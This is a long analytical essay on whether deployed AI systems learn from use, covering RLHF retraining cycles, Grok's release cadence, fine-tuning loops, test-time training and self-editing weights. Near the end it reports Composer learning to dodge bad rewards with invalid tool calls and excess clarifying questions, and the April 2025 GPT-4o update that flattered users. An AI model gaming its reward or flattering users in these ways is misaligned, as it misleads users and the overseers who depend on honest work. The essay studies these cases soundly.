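The graded view abandons the premise as people usually word it. If an agent that writes skill files for itself is an early continual learner, then continually learning systems exist. Adding "effective" changes the premise to a claim that no system learns well enough, which nobody can check without knowing how well is enough. The essay writers give no number. Part of their standard may also be too strict, since a reader pointed out that people's skills also decline without practice.

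The experiments suggest several possible thresholds for continual learning. If any reliable improvement from experience is enough, the systems in Continual Learning Bench already pass. A stricter test requires a learner to beat a simple program that saves old examples and replays them. In Continual-ARC, that program cut GLM-5.3 Flash's costs on familiar rules by 44%. The model's own notes cut them by at most 25% without advice and 74% with it, so whether the model passes depends on how much help it gets. A still stricter test requires improvement on new kinds of problems, which only weight training achieved in Continual-ARC. No system has yet met Patel's standard of learning a whole job as a person does.

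The lowest threshold seems right for judging the claim that no AI system learns continually, because a beginner who loses most games of chess is still playing chess. The stricter thresholds help predict which jobs AI can take over. People who have one of them in mind could state it, for example by writing that no deployed agent improves at unfamiliar tasks as fast as a new employee.

These thresholds all measure improvement, so they are not much use for detecting drift. In the poker task of Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the game's forced bets) per hand when the testers reset it each time, but only about 1.0 when it kept a notepad. By any of these standards it had failed to learn, yet its notes about earlier hands had changed how it played later ones. An evaluator who tested it only with an empty notepad would have expected it to play much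 better than it did.

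## Whether frequent releases and fine-tuning services count

A company can collect users' reactions to a model, train a new version on them, and then decide whether to release it. Some people don't consider this continual learning because the deployed model stays fixed until someone chooses to replace it. Others reply that the new version behaves differently because of how users reacted to the old one, regardless of who approved the change.

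### Weekly retraining with human feedback

This cycle is older than ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that Anthropic ran about once a week. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer.

Paid crowdworkers talked to the assistant and saw two possible responses at each step. They chose the better one or, if their job was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which response people will choose:

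P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward, and gave the new assistant to the crowdworkers. They added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, trained a new preference model and a new assistant, and planned to repeat this indefinitely.

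Bai and colleagues repeated the process because a preference model that has seen few very good responses can't reliably tell which of two such responses is better, and only a good assistant produces many of them. To test this, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models, and another on the same number, a third of which came from the weekly versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so people's reactions to one version did improve the next.

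But the researchers trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the last one. Only the growing collection of comparisons carried over. They also subtracted a small penalty from the reward as the assistant moved away from its starting point:

total reward = r − 0.001 × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the starting model. D was usually below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. Starting again each time probably did more than the penalty to stop changes from building up in the weights.

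It was useful that researchers could step in between collecting feedback and training the next model. Many of the project's early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful responses, so the assistant learned what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully. The researchers noticed this and partly corrected it by training on more requests for ordinary help. An automatic cycle with the same reward might have continued to reinforce the exaggerated replies.

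*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested the method outside chat. The researchers asked people to have an agent build towers, collected 55,000 attempts, and ran two rounds of feedback and retraining.

Companies can now train models on the public's reactions as well as those of paid workers. OpenAI may train on users' chats, and it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users. OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update, but that step did not stop the learned flattery from reaching the public.

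### Grok's weekly improvements

xAI (now SpaceXSI) promised to shorten this cycle for a general-purpose chatbot, Grok 4.20, which it released in public beta on 17 February 2026. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, Elon Musk confirmed on 18 March that weekly upgrades would continue and asked users for feedback. BASENOR connects these upgrades to a "Rapid Learning Architecture" and describes Grok as a living system. Asianet Newsable went further and reported that the beta would improve itself every week based on what users said.

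If Asianet Newsable's version is right, a leading general model was updating itself from use in early 2026, and the premise is false even for frontier systems. But Musk's promise, as BASENOR relays it, is compatible with a much more ordinary process in which engineers read the complaints, chose which faults to fix, and trained Grok on new examples or rewrote its instructions.

The public record fits the ordinary explanation better, though it is thin. BASENOR dates the second beta to 3 March, two weeks after the first. LatestLY reported that it followed instructions better, hallucinated less, and handled mathematical notation and multiple images better. These look like faults that engineers had decided to fix. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* for developers list Grok 4.20's arrival once, on 10 March, and have no weekly entries for it. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), a collection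 of documentation changes, includes three model names containing 0309, which suggests that developers were getting an unchanging version from 9 March.

BASENOR's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026) reports that in April Musk promised near-daily improvements to a beta of Grok 4.3, again with release notes. Grok 4.3 doesn't appear in SpaceXSI's developer notes. Those notes don't cover the consumer app, so the app's model could have changed weekly or daily without appearing in them, but any such intermediate checkpoints remain unconfirmed.

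On 28 June, Musk said SpaceX would instead release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. Grok 4.5 reached developers on 8 July, 4.6 on 12 August and 4.7 on 21 September, with gaps of 35 and 40 days. SpaceXSI's notes listed no successor as of 13 November.

Before its release, employees of SpaceX and Tesla used Grok 4.5 in a private beta. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, Musk said that reinforcement learning was steadily improving the model at the time. The model was therefore being trained while it was deployed internally. But the training he described may have used prepared tasks unrelated to how employees were using the model.

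### How a fine-tuning service works

Fine-tuning services leave the decision to update a model to the customer. Suppose an online shop wants its support assistant to answer like its best employees. It chooses a base model and uploads a training file. OpenAI offers three methods, each of which needs different material. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions with good answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses questions and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the answers given by the model being trained.

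OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the service samples several answers to each question, runs the customer's grader on them, and applies a policy gradient update. Cursor Tab uses the same general method, but with live users instead of a grader. A grader can be very simple. Microsoft (2026) gives a sample request that names the base model, the training file and a grader that only checks a string of text.

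The provider saves the result as a small adapter or as a full copy of the changed weights, and gives it a name, which the shop puts in its software. From then on, the shop's customers talk to that model, and nothing they say affects its weights unless the shop orders another round of training.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may already have ended in practice, because OpenAI's guide listed only o4-mini as supported, and OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on 23 October.

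Other providers expanded their fine-tuning services earlier in the year. Microsoft made o4-mini training available in more regions in April. Amazon Web Services added reinforcement fine-tuning for twelve more models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). All twelve have openly available weights, and one is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Customers can therefore still buy fine-tuning in late 2026, but they have fewer options for tuning a leading closed model.

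A customer who fine-tunes a closed model also depends on the provider to keep the tuned model available. OpenAI will serve a tuned model only until it retires the base model. The customer can keep the training file and use it to tune another model, but can't take the tuned weights.

### When a customer's retraining becomes a loop

One round of fine-tuning on examples written by employees is not learning from deployment. The shop could instead write a script that runs every Sunday night. The script would collect the week's conversations, send the answers that customers rated as good for supervised fine-tuning, and put the new model into service if it passed a test of 200 questions about deliveries. Nobody would read the conversations or approve the result.

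Say the assistant offers a refund in 10% of its answers. Customers rate 90% of those answers as good, compared with 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, the script keeps 90 with refunds and 540 without, so refunds make up 14% of the training examples. If the new model offers refunds as often as its examples do, the same thing happens again the next Sunday from a higher starting point:

| Sundays so far | Answers that offer a refund |
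|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 12 | 94% |

Each round multiplies the odds of a refund by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A real model wouldn't copy its examples so exactly, and customers might grow less enthusiastic about refunds as refunds became common. But the table shows why a loop can change a model much more than a single round of the same training. The selection causes the change, because refunds would stay at about 10% if the script kept every conversation.

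Starting each round from the original base model wouldn't prevent this, because the habit passes from one version to the next through the answers in the training file. The shop would have to mix in other examples or check how often the assistant offered refunds. The 200 delivery questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

Suppose a company runs a script that orders a new fine-tuning job every Sunday, using that week's conversations with its assistant. The assistant learns from use by any reasonable standard, even though the fine-tuning service trains fixed models and each order may look like any other to the provider. It is unclear how many customers run such scripts, so the existence of fine-tuning services doesn't refute the premise that deployed systems don't learn from use. But any company with enough traffic and little concern about what the model learns could easily build a counterexample.

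### Whether a line of models can learn

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases or customers' fine-tuning as continual learning, because neither is continuous or autonomous. They make this distinction because current safety tests assume that a system treats all users alike and doesn't change over time. A developer who releases a new version deliberately breaks the second assumption, but at a known moment, so evaluators can rerun their tests. They can't do that for a system that changes after every session and differently for every user.

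This is a sensible boundary for deciding which systems need new kinds of tests, but it works less well as an account of what learning is. A single round of fine-tuning happens once, whereas the shop's Sunday script is continuous and runs without anyone's help. Weekly releases are harder to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow continual learning to happen centrally, in one model that everyone shares, so a model like that would count if it changed every Sunday because of its users, unless the human decision disqualified it.

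Their own recommendations suggest that a system can count as a continual learner even if developers control its learning. They want developers to limit how much experience a system accumulates, before its behaviour becomes hard to predict, and to install circuit breakers that pause or reverse its learning. By their account, a system with these safeguards would still be a continual learner. They also use fine-tuning results as evidence of what may go wrong with continual learning, such as cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave more widely.

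The opposing view is that a line of models can learn even if no single model does. Human knowledge has grown over thousands of years mainly because each generation taught the next. Similarly, a million copies of one model could each work for a week, and their developer could use the best of their experience to train a successor. If the successor starts from the old model's weights, training it is the same operation as updating the old model.

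One reply, also made in the debate over midtraining, is that a model trained on last month's sessions still has no record of this week's events. When each version of a model learns from the work of earlier ones, it can also repeat their mistakes. If one version makes a confident error and the next learns from it, later versions will treat the error as established unless an outside source, such as an experiment or a customer, corrects it.

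A more serious objection is that the company is learning, not the model. Car makers also read complaints and build better cars, and nobody thinks that cars learn. The important difference seems to be whether information from use can reach the weights without an engineer having to understand it first. An engineer who fixes a car's brakes has to work out what is wrong with them. In Anthropic's weekly cycle, thousands of choices shaped the preference model, and through it the assistant, without anyone having to state what those choices had in common. As a result, the assistants developed a tendency to recommend therapy, which nobody intended.

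On this test, some lines of models learn and others don't, regardless of how often the company releases them. A version of Grok that fixes five complaints chosen by engineers is closer to the car, while one trained directly on millions of ratings is closer to Anthropic's assistant. Training each model from scratch, as Musk planned, stops anything from passing from one model to the next through the weights, but a lesson can still pass through the data, as it does with the shop's refunds.

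### Two hours, a week and 120 days

The interval between updates still gets much of the attention. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) treats it as a setting in a training procedure. In each round, the developer updates the model and then collects m new comparisons. If m is 1, every comparison changes the model. Language model developers use a very large m because, according to the paper, updates are expensive.

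To see what difference the interval makes, suppose an update to Cursor Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day, introduces a fault that affects one request in a million, and one affected user in a hundred complains.

| Time between updates | Requests to each version | Versions a year | Requests affected by the fault | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33 million | 4,380 | 33 | 0.3 |
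| 1 week | 2.8 billion | 52 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 120 days | 48 billion | 3 | 48,000 | 480 |

A short interval between releases limits the harm from a fault if the next version happens to lack it. But if a version lasts only two hours, there is about a 72% chance that nobody will complain before it is replaced. If the fault survives into later versions, users will eventually complain, and the developer will have to find out which of many updates caused it. With 120 days between releases, far more people encounter the fault, but the developer knows which update caused it.

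The table shows no interval at which frequent releases become continual learning. The time between updates matters only relative to how long other things take. If the weights changed in less time than a typical conversation lasts, the model would change while users were talking to it. If harm takes a month to come to light, a company that updates weekly will have released four more versions by then. If a proper safety test takes three days, a company can fit it between weekly updates but not between updates two hours apart.

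A company could try to get around the last problem by testing one version while it trains the next. This is difficult with on-policy training, where a three-day test would delay every training step by three days. That difficulty is a better reason than the cycle's length to treat Cursor's cycle differently from a quarterly release.

For drift, the strength of the release gate matters more than the time between releases. The gate is the tests and the decision that a new version must pass before it reaches users. The shop's Sunday script runs 84 times less often than Cursor Tab's cycle, but it is hard to argue that it is safer. A monthly release can be just as poorly checked if the company tests only for coding ability, or compares each version only with the one before.

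A model that is updated only with strict human approval can still be learning. A pupil whose teacher checks every exercise is learning, probably better than one whose teacher doesn't. Human approval affects what the model learns and how informative a six-month-old safety test is about the current version. Someone who defends the premise by saying that people approve every update is making a claim about oversight. That claim may well be true of most frontier models, but it would be clearer to present it as a claim about oversight.

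### What companies would have to disclose

Companies already publish some of what outsiders need. OpenAI gives dated names to many of the models it sells to developers, and promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. It scheduled the GPT-4o version dated 13 May 2024 to shut down in October 2026, more than two years later. Businesses that build on a model evidently value its staying the same.

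Undated names are less informative. SpaceXSI offers its speech model under the name grok-voice-latest. In October it switched that name to version 3.0, which automatically upgraded software using it. SpaceXSI announced the change, but without the announcement, a customer might have noticed only that the voice assistant was behaving differently.

Neither practice shows whether users' reactions helped train the new version. To settle the case of Grok 4.20, SpaceXSI would have to publish the dates on which the consumer app's weights changed and say whether reactions to one version were used to train the next. It would also have to say whether those reactions were used directly as rewards or whether engineers first decided what to fix. The weekly upgrades were ordinary releases on a fast schedule if engineers chose the fixes, but if the ratings went straight into training, Grok was learning from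 its users every week.

Judging the release gate would take different information: what the company tested besides ability, which earlier version it used for comparison, and who could stop a release. The most useful figure might be the number of new versions the company trained and then rejected. A company that has released 50 updates without rejecting any may have an excellent training process, or tests that are too easy to pass. Publishing the number, with the reason for each rejection, would help distinguish these cases without revealing how the company calculates its rewards.

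## Whether weights that change during use count

A release gate can only stop a change that happens before release. With test-time training, some of a model's weights change while it reads a user's text, so the network that finishes an answer differs slightly from the one evaluators tested. This appears to be what defenders of the premise say doesn't happen, although the change may disappear when the conversation ends and may affect only one person. Whether it counts as continual learning depends on how long a change has to last and how many people it has to reach.

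### A memory that trains as it reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention with a small second network that serves as a long-term memory, building on earlier work about layers that train while they process text. The goal was to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Titans applies attention to a limited stretch of text at a time and relies on the memory for anything older, which let it handle more than 2 million tokens.

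As in ordinary attention, the model computes a key k and a value v for each token. An ordinary transformer would store them in a list. Titans instead trains the memory network M to produce v when it receives k, using the squared error as the loss:

ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is large when the memory predicted the value badly. Behrouz and colleagues call it the surprise, by analogy with people, who remember unexpected events better. After token t, the memory's weights change as follows:

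S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

Here θ is the step size. The momentum term η carries over part of the previous surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage. The decay term α erases part of the memory, or nearly all of it when α is near 1. The model sets all three for each token, as it learned to do during its original training. To recall something, it passes a query through M without changing any weights.

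Suppose the memory M is a single number that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, the step size is 0.25, and there is no momentum or decay. The loss is (M − 1)² and its gradient is 2(M − 1). At the first token the gradient is −2, so M rises by 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is −1 and M rises to 0.75. Each repetition halves the remaining error. The memory now returns 0.75 for the key, when it would have returned 0 at the start of the conversation. It learned this from the user's text by the same kind of step that developers use in training.

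If the product resets M to 0 when the session ends, nothing persists. Decay can erase most of M well before then. With α at 0.1, ten tokens unrelated to this key would reduce M from 0.75 to about 0.26. But a developer could save M at 0.75 and load it the following week. The equations are the same either way, so whether a Titans model learns from one session to the next depends on what its developer stores.

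Weights can also change without the model learning anything useful. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes an independent reimplementation of Titans, tested on language, recommendation and time-series forecasting. The memory made up for some of the information lost when the model processed a text in pieces. But updating the memory alone, with the rest of the network frozen, did not produce meaningful learning at test time. The original experiments also used small models, with 170 million to 760 million parameters.

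### Updates at several speeds

In Titans, the layers that compute keys and values stay fixed during use, as does most of the model's general knowledge. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Hope in which much more of the network can change. The paper notes that the parts of an ordinary transformer work at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the fully connected layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change during use.

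Hope replaces those layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block keeps its weights fixed while the model reads a stretch of text, then updates them once based on the whole stretch. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while slow blocks keep it for longer. Suppose the fastest block updates every 500 tokens and the slowest every 50,000. In a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the fast block would change 40 times and the slow one not at all. If a long project ran to 5 million tokens in one session, the slow block would change 100 times. How long the model retains what it learns therefore depends partly on how much work the user does before a reset.

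One experiment tested this with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. The model had to learn to translate one and then the other within a single context. With ordinary in-context learning, it largely forgot the first language once it began learning the second. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that with three update speeds, it did nearly as well as a model that had to learn only one language. This meets the oldest definition of continual learning, which doesn't require what is learned to last beyond the session.

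The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Composer's base model is more than 700 times as large. For a variant that keeps ordinary attention, the researchers replaced the fully connected layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. Before a test with texts of up to 10 million tokens, Hope needed ordinary fine-tuning to adapt its slowest blocks to the task, so some of the slow learning took place before the test.

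*Nested Learning* also defines learning broadly enough to include all of this. Behrouz and colleagues treat any change in a network caused by an input as a memory, and learning as the process of acquiring useful memories. They accept that attention then counts too, since it adapts to whatever is in the context window. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't help judge whether current deployment practices amount to continual learning, because every chatbot would qualify. Behrouz and colleagues still describe today's products as largely static after deployment.

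Samuel Hammond's comparison between attention and a weight update raises the same difficulty. If attention can have much the same effect as a gradient step, it seems arbitrary to count a Titans memory that the developer wipes at the end of a session but not an ordinary context window. Anyone who thinks only weight changes matter would have to explain why a weight change that lasts an hour matters more than a context change that lasts just as long. The usual reasons are that weight changes are hard to read and hard to undo, but a reset completely undoes the changes to the Titans memory.

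### Later work on models that change themselves

A newer method, end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E), does not use a separate memory network. According to NVIDIA, the model compresses what it reads into its own weights by predicting the next token, which is also how language models first learn. *Learning Long Context at Inference* explains that the model reads 1,000 tokens at a time and uses its prediction error to adjust the fully connected layers in the last quarter of the network. A book of 128,000 tokens would therefore produce 128 updates.

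Before release, the developers train the model to learn from documents, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a chunk of text and updates itself, as it will in use. The outer loop checks how well the updated model predicts text and adjusts the starting weights so that such updates will help more. As with Titans, a developer would still have to save the changed weights for the model to keep what it learned in later conversations.

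In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues described a very different method, which uses no gradients, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python environment. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times and execute up to 200 pieces of code. It looked for the cause of its mistakes, wrote new values into its weights, and compared the edited version with the original on the same problems.

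One of its tools weakens what a weight matrix W writes in a chosen direction u:

W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

If W would have written 10 units in the direction u and α is 0.3, the edited matrix writes 7 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Such an edit is useful if the model can find a direction associated with a particular fault. A common fault was failing to finish. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens.

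The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion one withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve any test problems, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A company that let a model of that size install its own edits without a test could break its product.

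Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. In these sessions, the framework ran one extra test of each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three, two of which brought statistically significant gains. But every session attempted the same task starting from the original weights. A submitted edit replaced the version in use, but the next session did not build on it. This is closer to searching repeatedly for a good edit than to gaining experience over eight days, as a person would.

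In a second experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model repaired a copy of itself after the researchers had filled eight rows of one matrix with noise. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 mathematics test problems, and the repaired copy solved 33%. The model used only mathematics to find the repair, but the repair also brought the copy back to 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image problems, so a lasting edit can evidently affect tasks that were not used to develop it.

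These edits last longer than anything in Titans or Hope, because they stay as long as someone serves the edited checkpoint, and they reach everyone who uses it. They still fall short of continual learning because the researchers supplied the problems and correct answers and started each session, so the model did not learn from its users. If a company gave an agent the same tools every night, along with a record of the day's failed tasks, the result would be continual learning by almost any definition, and a defender of the premise could only argue that nobody has done this yet.

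Most of this work concerns research models. The best-known remark about products is from Jeff Dean of Google. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that he mentioned Titans as something future Gemini models might incorporate. This is evidence that Google is interested in the method, but it doesn't show that Google uses it. As with live training, though, a company could use such a method without announcing it.

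### Weights for a single customer

A company can make lessons last by training them into weights it keeps for one customer, if it accepts the cost of serving separate weights. The memory start-up Engram (2026) launched publicly on 23 June with $98 million in funding to sell such a service. It describes the result as a "compact, continuously improving memory" unique to each customer, and says its models can match leading ones with up to 100 times fewer tokens.

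The saving comes from not rereading the same files. In Engram's example, a 70,000-word legal contract takes about 400 kilobytes as text, but the keys and values that a model computes from it can exceed 100 gigabytes. Engram would rather have a model study the contract in advance and keep something much smaller.

Simply training the model on a company's documents doesn't work well. In *Scaling Compute on Context*, a talk given shortly after the launch, Morris (2026) used the example of a set of annual financial reports. Training can continue until the model has memorised the reports and predicts them almost perfectly, but it then can't answer a question unless the question and its answer were already in the text.

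A better method has the model write questions and answers about a document. Suppose a contract requires 60 days' notice to cancel. With the contract in its context window, the model can answer a question about the notice period. The trainers then remove the contract and adjust the weights until the model gives similar probabilities to the words of that answer. Cursor used the same method with hints when it trained Composer 2.5. Morris points out that this eventually stops helping because the model learns everything in the questions it has written, and someone then has to find a way to produce harder ones.

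This plateau seems a smaller problem for continual learning than for Engram's hope of giving models ever deeper expertise. A company produces new documents every day, so the model would not run out of things to learn. The harder part is training it on new documents without damaging what it learned from earlier ones.

### What Engram does now

Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the company was already training a separate model for each team within customers' workspaces, mostly through adapters. It started with teams because they keep more orderly records than individuals do. The method needs access to a model's weights, so it is easiest with open models, although Engram could also work with the owner of a closed one.

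The partnerships appear to be at an early stage. At the launch, Notion was testing Engram's models in its own agents, and Microsoft was testing them in Microsoft 365. AI Engineer's *Engram*, a company profile checked in late August, lists an agent interface for large shared workspaces as the company's first product and still describes the Microsoft work as a pilot. It also mentions research with the legal AI company Harvey in which agents use trained memory alongside written notes and document search.

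How often the weights change is less clear. Engram's chief technology officer said in the launch announcement that "we do that studying once, ahead of time", which sounds like ordinary fine-tuning. Calcalist's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation* reported that the design lets models adapt to new data "within seconds or hours", and quoted chief executive Dan Biderman as saying they adapt autonomously to each customer. Engram advertised on ZipRecruiter for an engineer to build systems that regularly take in data "for continual training" and to design storage for "per-user model weights". A company still hiring someone to design this storage probably doesn't yet update many customers' weights every few minutes, as in Chan's picture of a model for every large firm.

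Other statements are plainly about the future. On its website, Engram describes its models as "always training", but Lin told Sequoia Capital that everyone was still waiting for the first convincing demonstration, an AI intern that people can teach over time and that really improves. In a job advertisement that appears as Rezi's *Research Scientist at Engram Lab*, the company says a new researcher would tackle problems including catastrophic forgetting and repeated updates, and explore ways for models to improve from feedback in real use. On the website of General Catalyst, one of its investors, Engram states that models don't currently learn from a company's data and adds, "We want to change this".

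Engram already trains weights for particular customers, but learning continuously from how they use the model is still largely an aim. Training a model on ten years of contracts is ordinary fine-tuning. If the model is also trained every week on the agent's failed searches from the week before and on the lawyers' corrections, then events in deployment are changing its weights. Lin mentioned both kinds of material.

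Engram would run this cycle for its customers, who could also build a similar one themselves with Prime Intellect's platform or a fine-tuning service.

Cartridges, one of its founders' inventions from before the company existed, also makes it less clear what counts as "the weights." It uses practice conversations to train a compact set of keys and values for a collection of documents, which the model then loads as if it had just read them. The model's own weights don't change, but gradient steps produce the set, and nobody can read it like a note. For anyone worried about what a system has learned, this makes the set much more like a weight update than a memory file, although its owner can delete it as easily as a memory file.

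### How long, and for whom

The table shows how these cases fare under three definitions of continual learning.

| What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Sequence of tasks without forgetting | Any persistent update during deployment | Levels of Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans or Hope weights that reset | One session | One user | Only for tasks before the reset | No, unless the session is very long | CL1 |
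| The same weights, saved for later | Many sessions | One user | Yes, if earlier lessons survive | Yes | CL3 |
| Customer's weights, trained once on an archive | Until the customer replaces them | One organisation | No | No | Outside the levels |
| Customer's weights, retrained automatically on new use | Many updates | One organisation | Yes, if earlier lessons survive | Yes | CL3 |
| Checkpoint edited by the model on set problems | Until someone replaces it | Everyone who uses it | No, because each session starts afresh | No, because users' experience plays no part | Outside the levels |

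None of the definitions requires a change to reach a minimum number of people. A memory saved for one person meets all three if earlier lessons survive, while an edited checkpoint used by a million people may meet none. This seems right, since an employee can learn her job without her colleagues learning anything. Anyone who excludes customer-specific weights because the shared model stays the same would also have to say that she hasn't learned because her colleagues stayed the same.

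Reach matters more for deciding how to handle such systems. If 1,000 organisations each had a version that changed every night, there would be 365,000 new versions a year, compared with 4,380 for Cursor Tab at one every two hours. Evaluators could test a sample of them, but results from testing the original model would not apply exactly to any of them.

Duration is harder to settle because a session has no set length. Under the looser definition, persistence is a matter of degree, so a Titans memory could qualify within a single session lasting several months if it retained what it had learned long after the original text had left the attention window.

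Abel and colleagues focus on whether the best agents ever stop learning, not on how long they keep any particular lesson. An agent in a market that changes every hour may do best if it forgets yesterday's prices, so a memory that decays steadily could suit it well, and it could keep learning for years. By contrast, a system reset to the same starting point every evening would have to relearn each morning what it knew the night before.

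To count as continual learning in a deployed system, a weight change should at least still affect the model's behaviour when the user returns with a new piece of work. Test-time training that ends with a reset does not meet this standard, so it leaves the premise unchanged. Saving the updated weights, even for one user, would be enough to meet it and would require no new learning method. Engram's service would meet it once it regularly trained a customer's model on that customer's use of it, but the company's public statements so far describe pilots and plans more clearly than regular training already in operation.

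## Whether learning after deployment already changes values

A system could keep everything its users teach it for years and still learn only facts and skills. A model that learns from a law firm's contracts can get better at answering questions about notice periods without becoming any more or less honest. Research on value drift concerns changes in what a system tends to pursue, permit or refuse. People who agree that some deployed systems learn still disagree about whether such changes already happen.

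Researchers can't read a model's values off its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour. A change in behaviour looks like a change in values if it affects what the model does when two aims conflict, such as pleasing a user and telling the truth, and also appears in situations unlike those where the model learned it. Otherwise, it looks more like a habit.

### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

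Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions during live training on which Composer learned to dodge a bad reward without doing better work.

One involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor was discarding every training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Discarding these examples still made invalid calls more likely, because policy gradient training lowers the probability of badly rewarded actions, and the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. On a hard task, each genuine attempt that fails loses some probability, and the invalid call gains part of it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company first noticed the problem.

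The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward favoured more questions without limit, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

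Experience in deployment caused both changes, so they are the clearest field evidence that use can alter what a model tends to do. They are weaker evidence that use changes a model's values. Composer did put a good score ahead of the user's task, but both behaviours are narrow, and Jackson and colleagues report no test of whether it also became evasive in other ways, such as being less willing to admit mistakes.

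They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users object and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That seems right for a coding agent that stops writing code, but it is less reassuring when users enjoy the fault, since they may not object to it.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to put a user's approval ahead of accuracy or the user's interests is called sycophancy.

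OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins 0.77 to 0.54. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.65.

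OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and user tests instead. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

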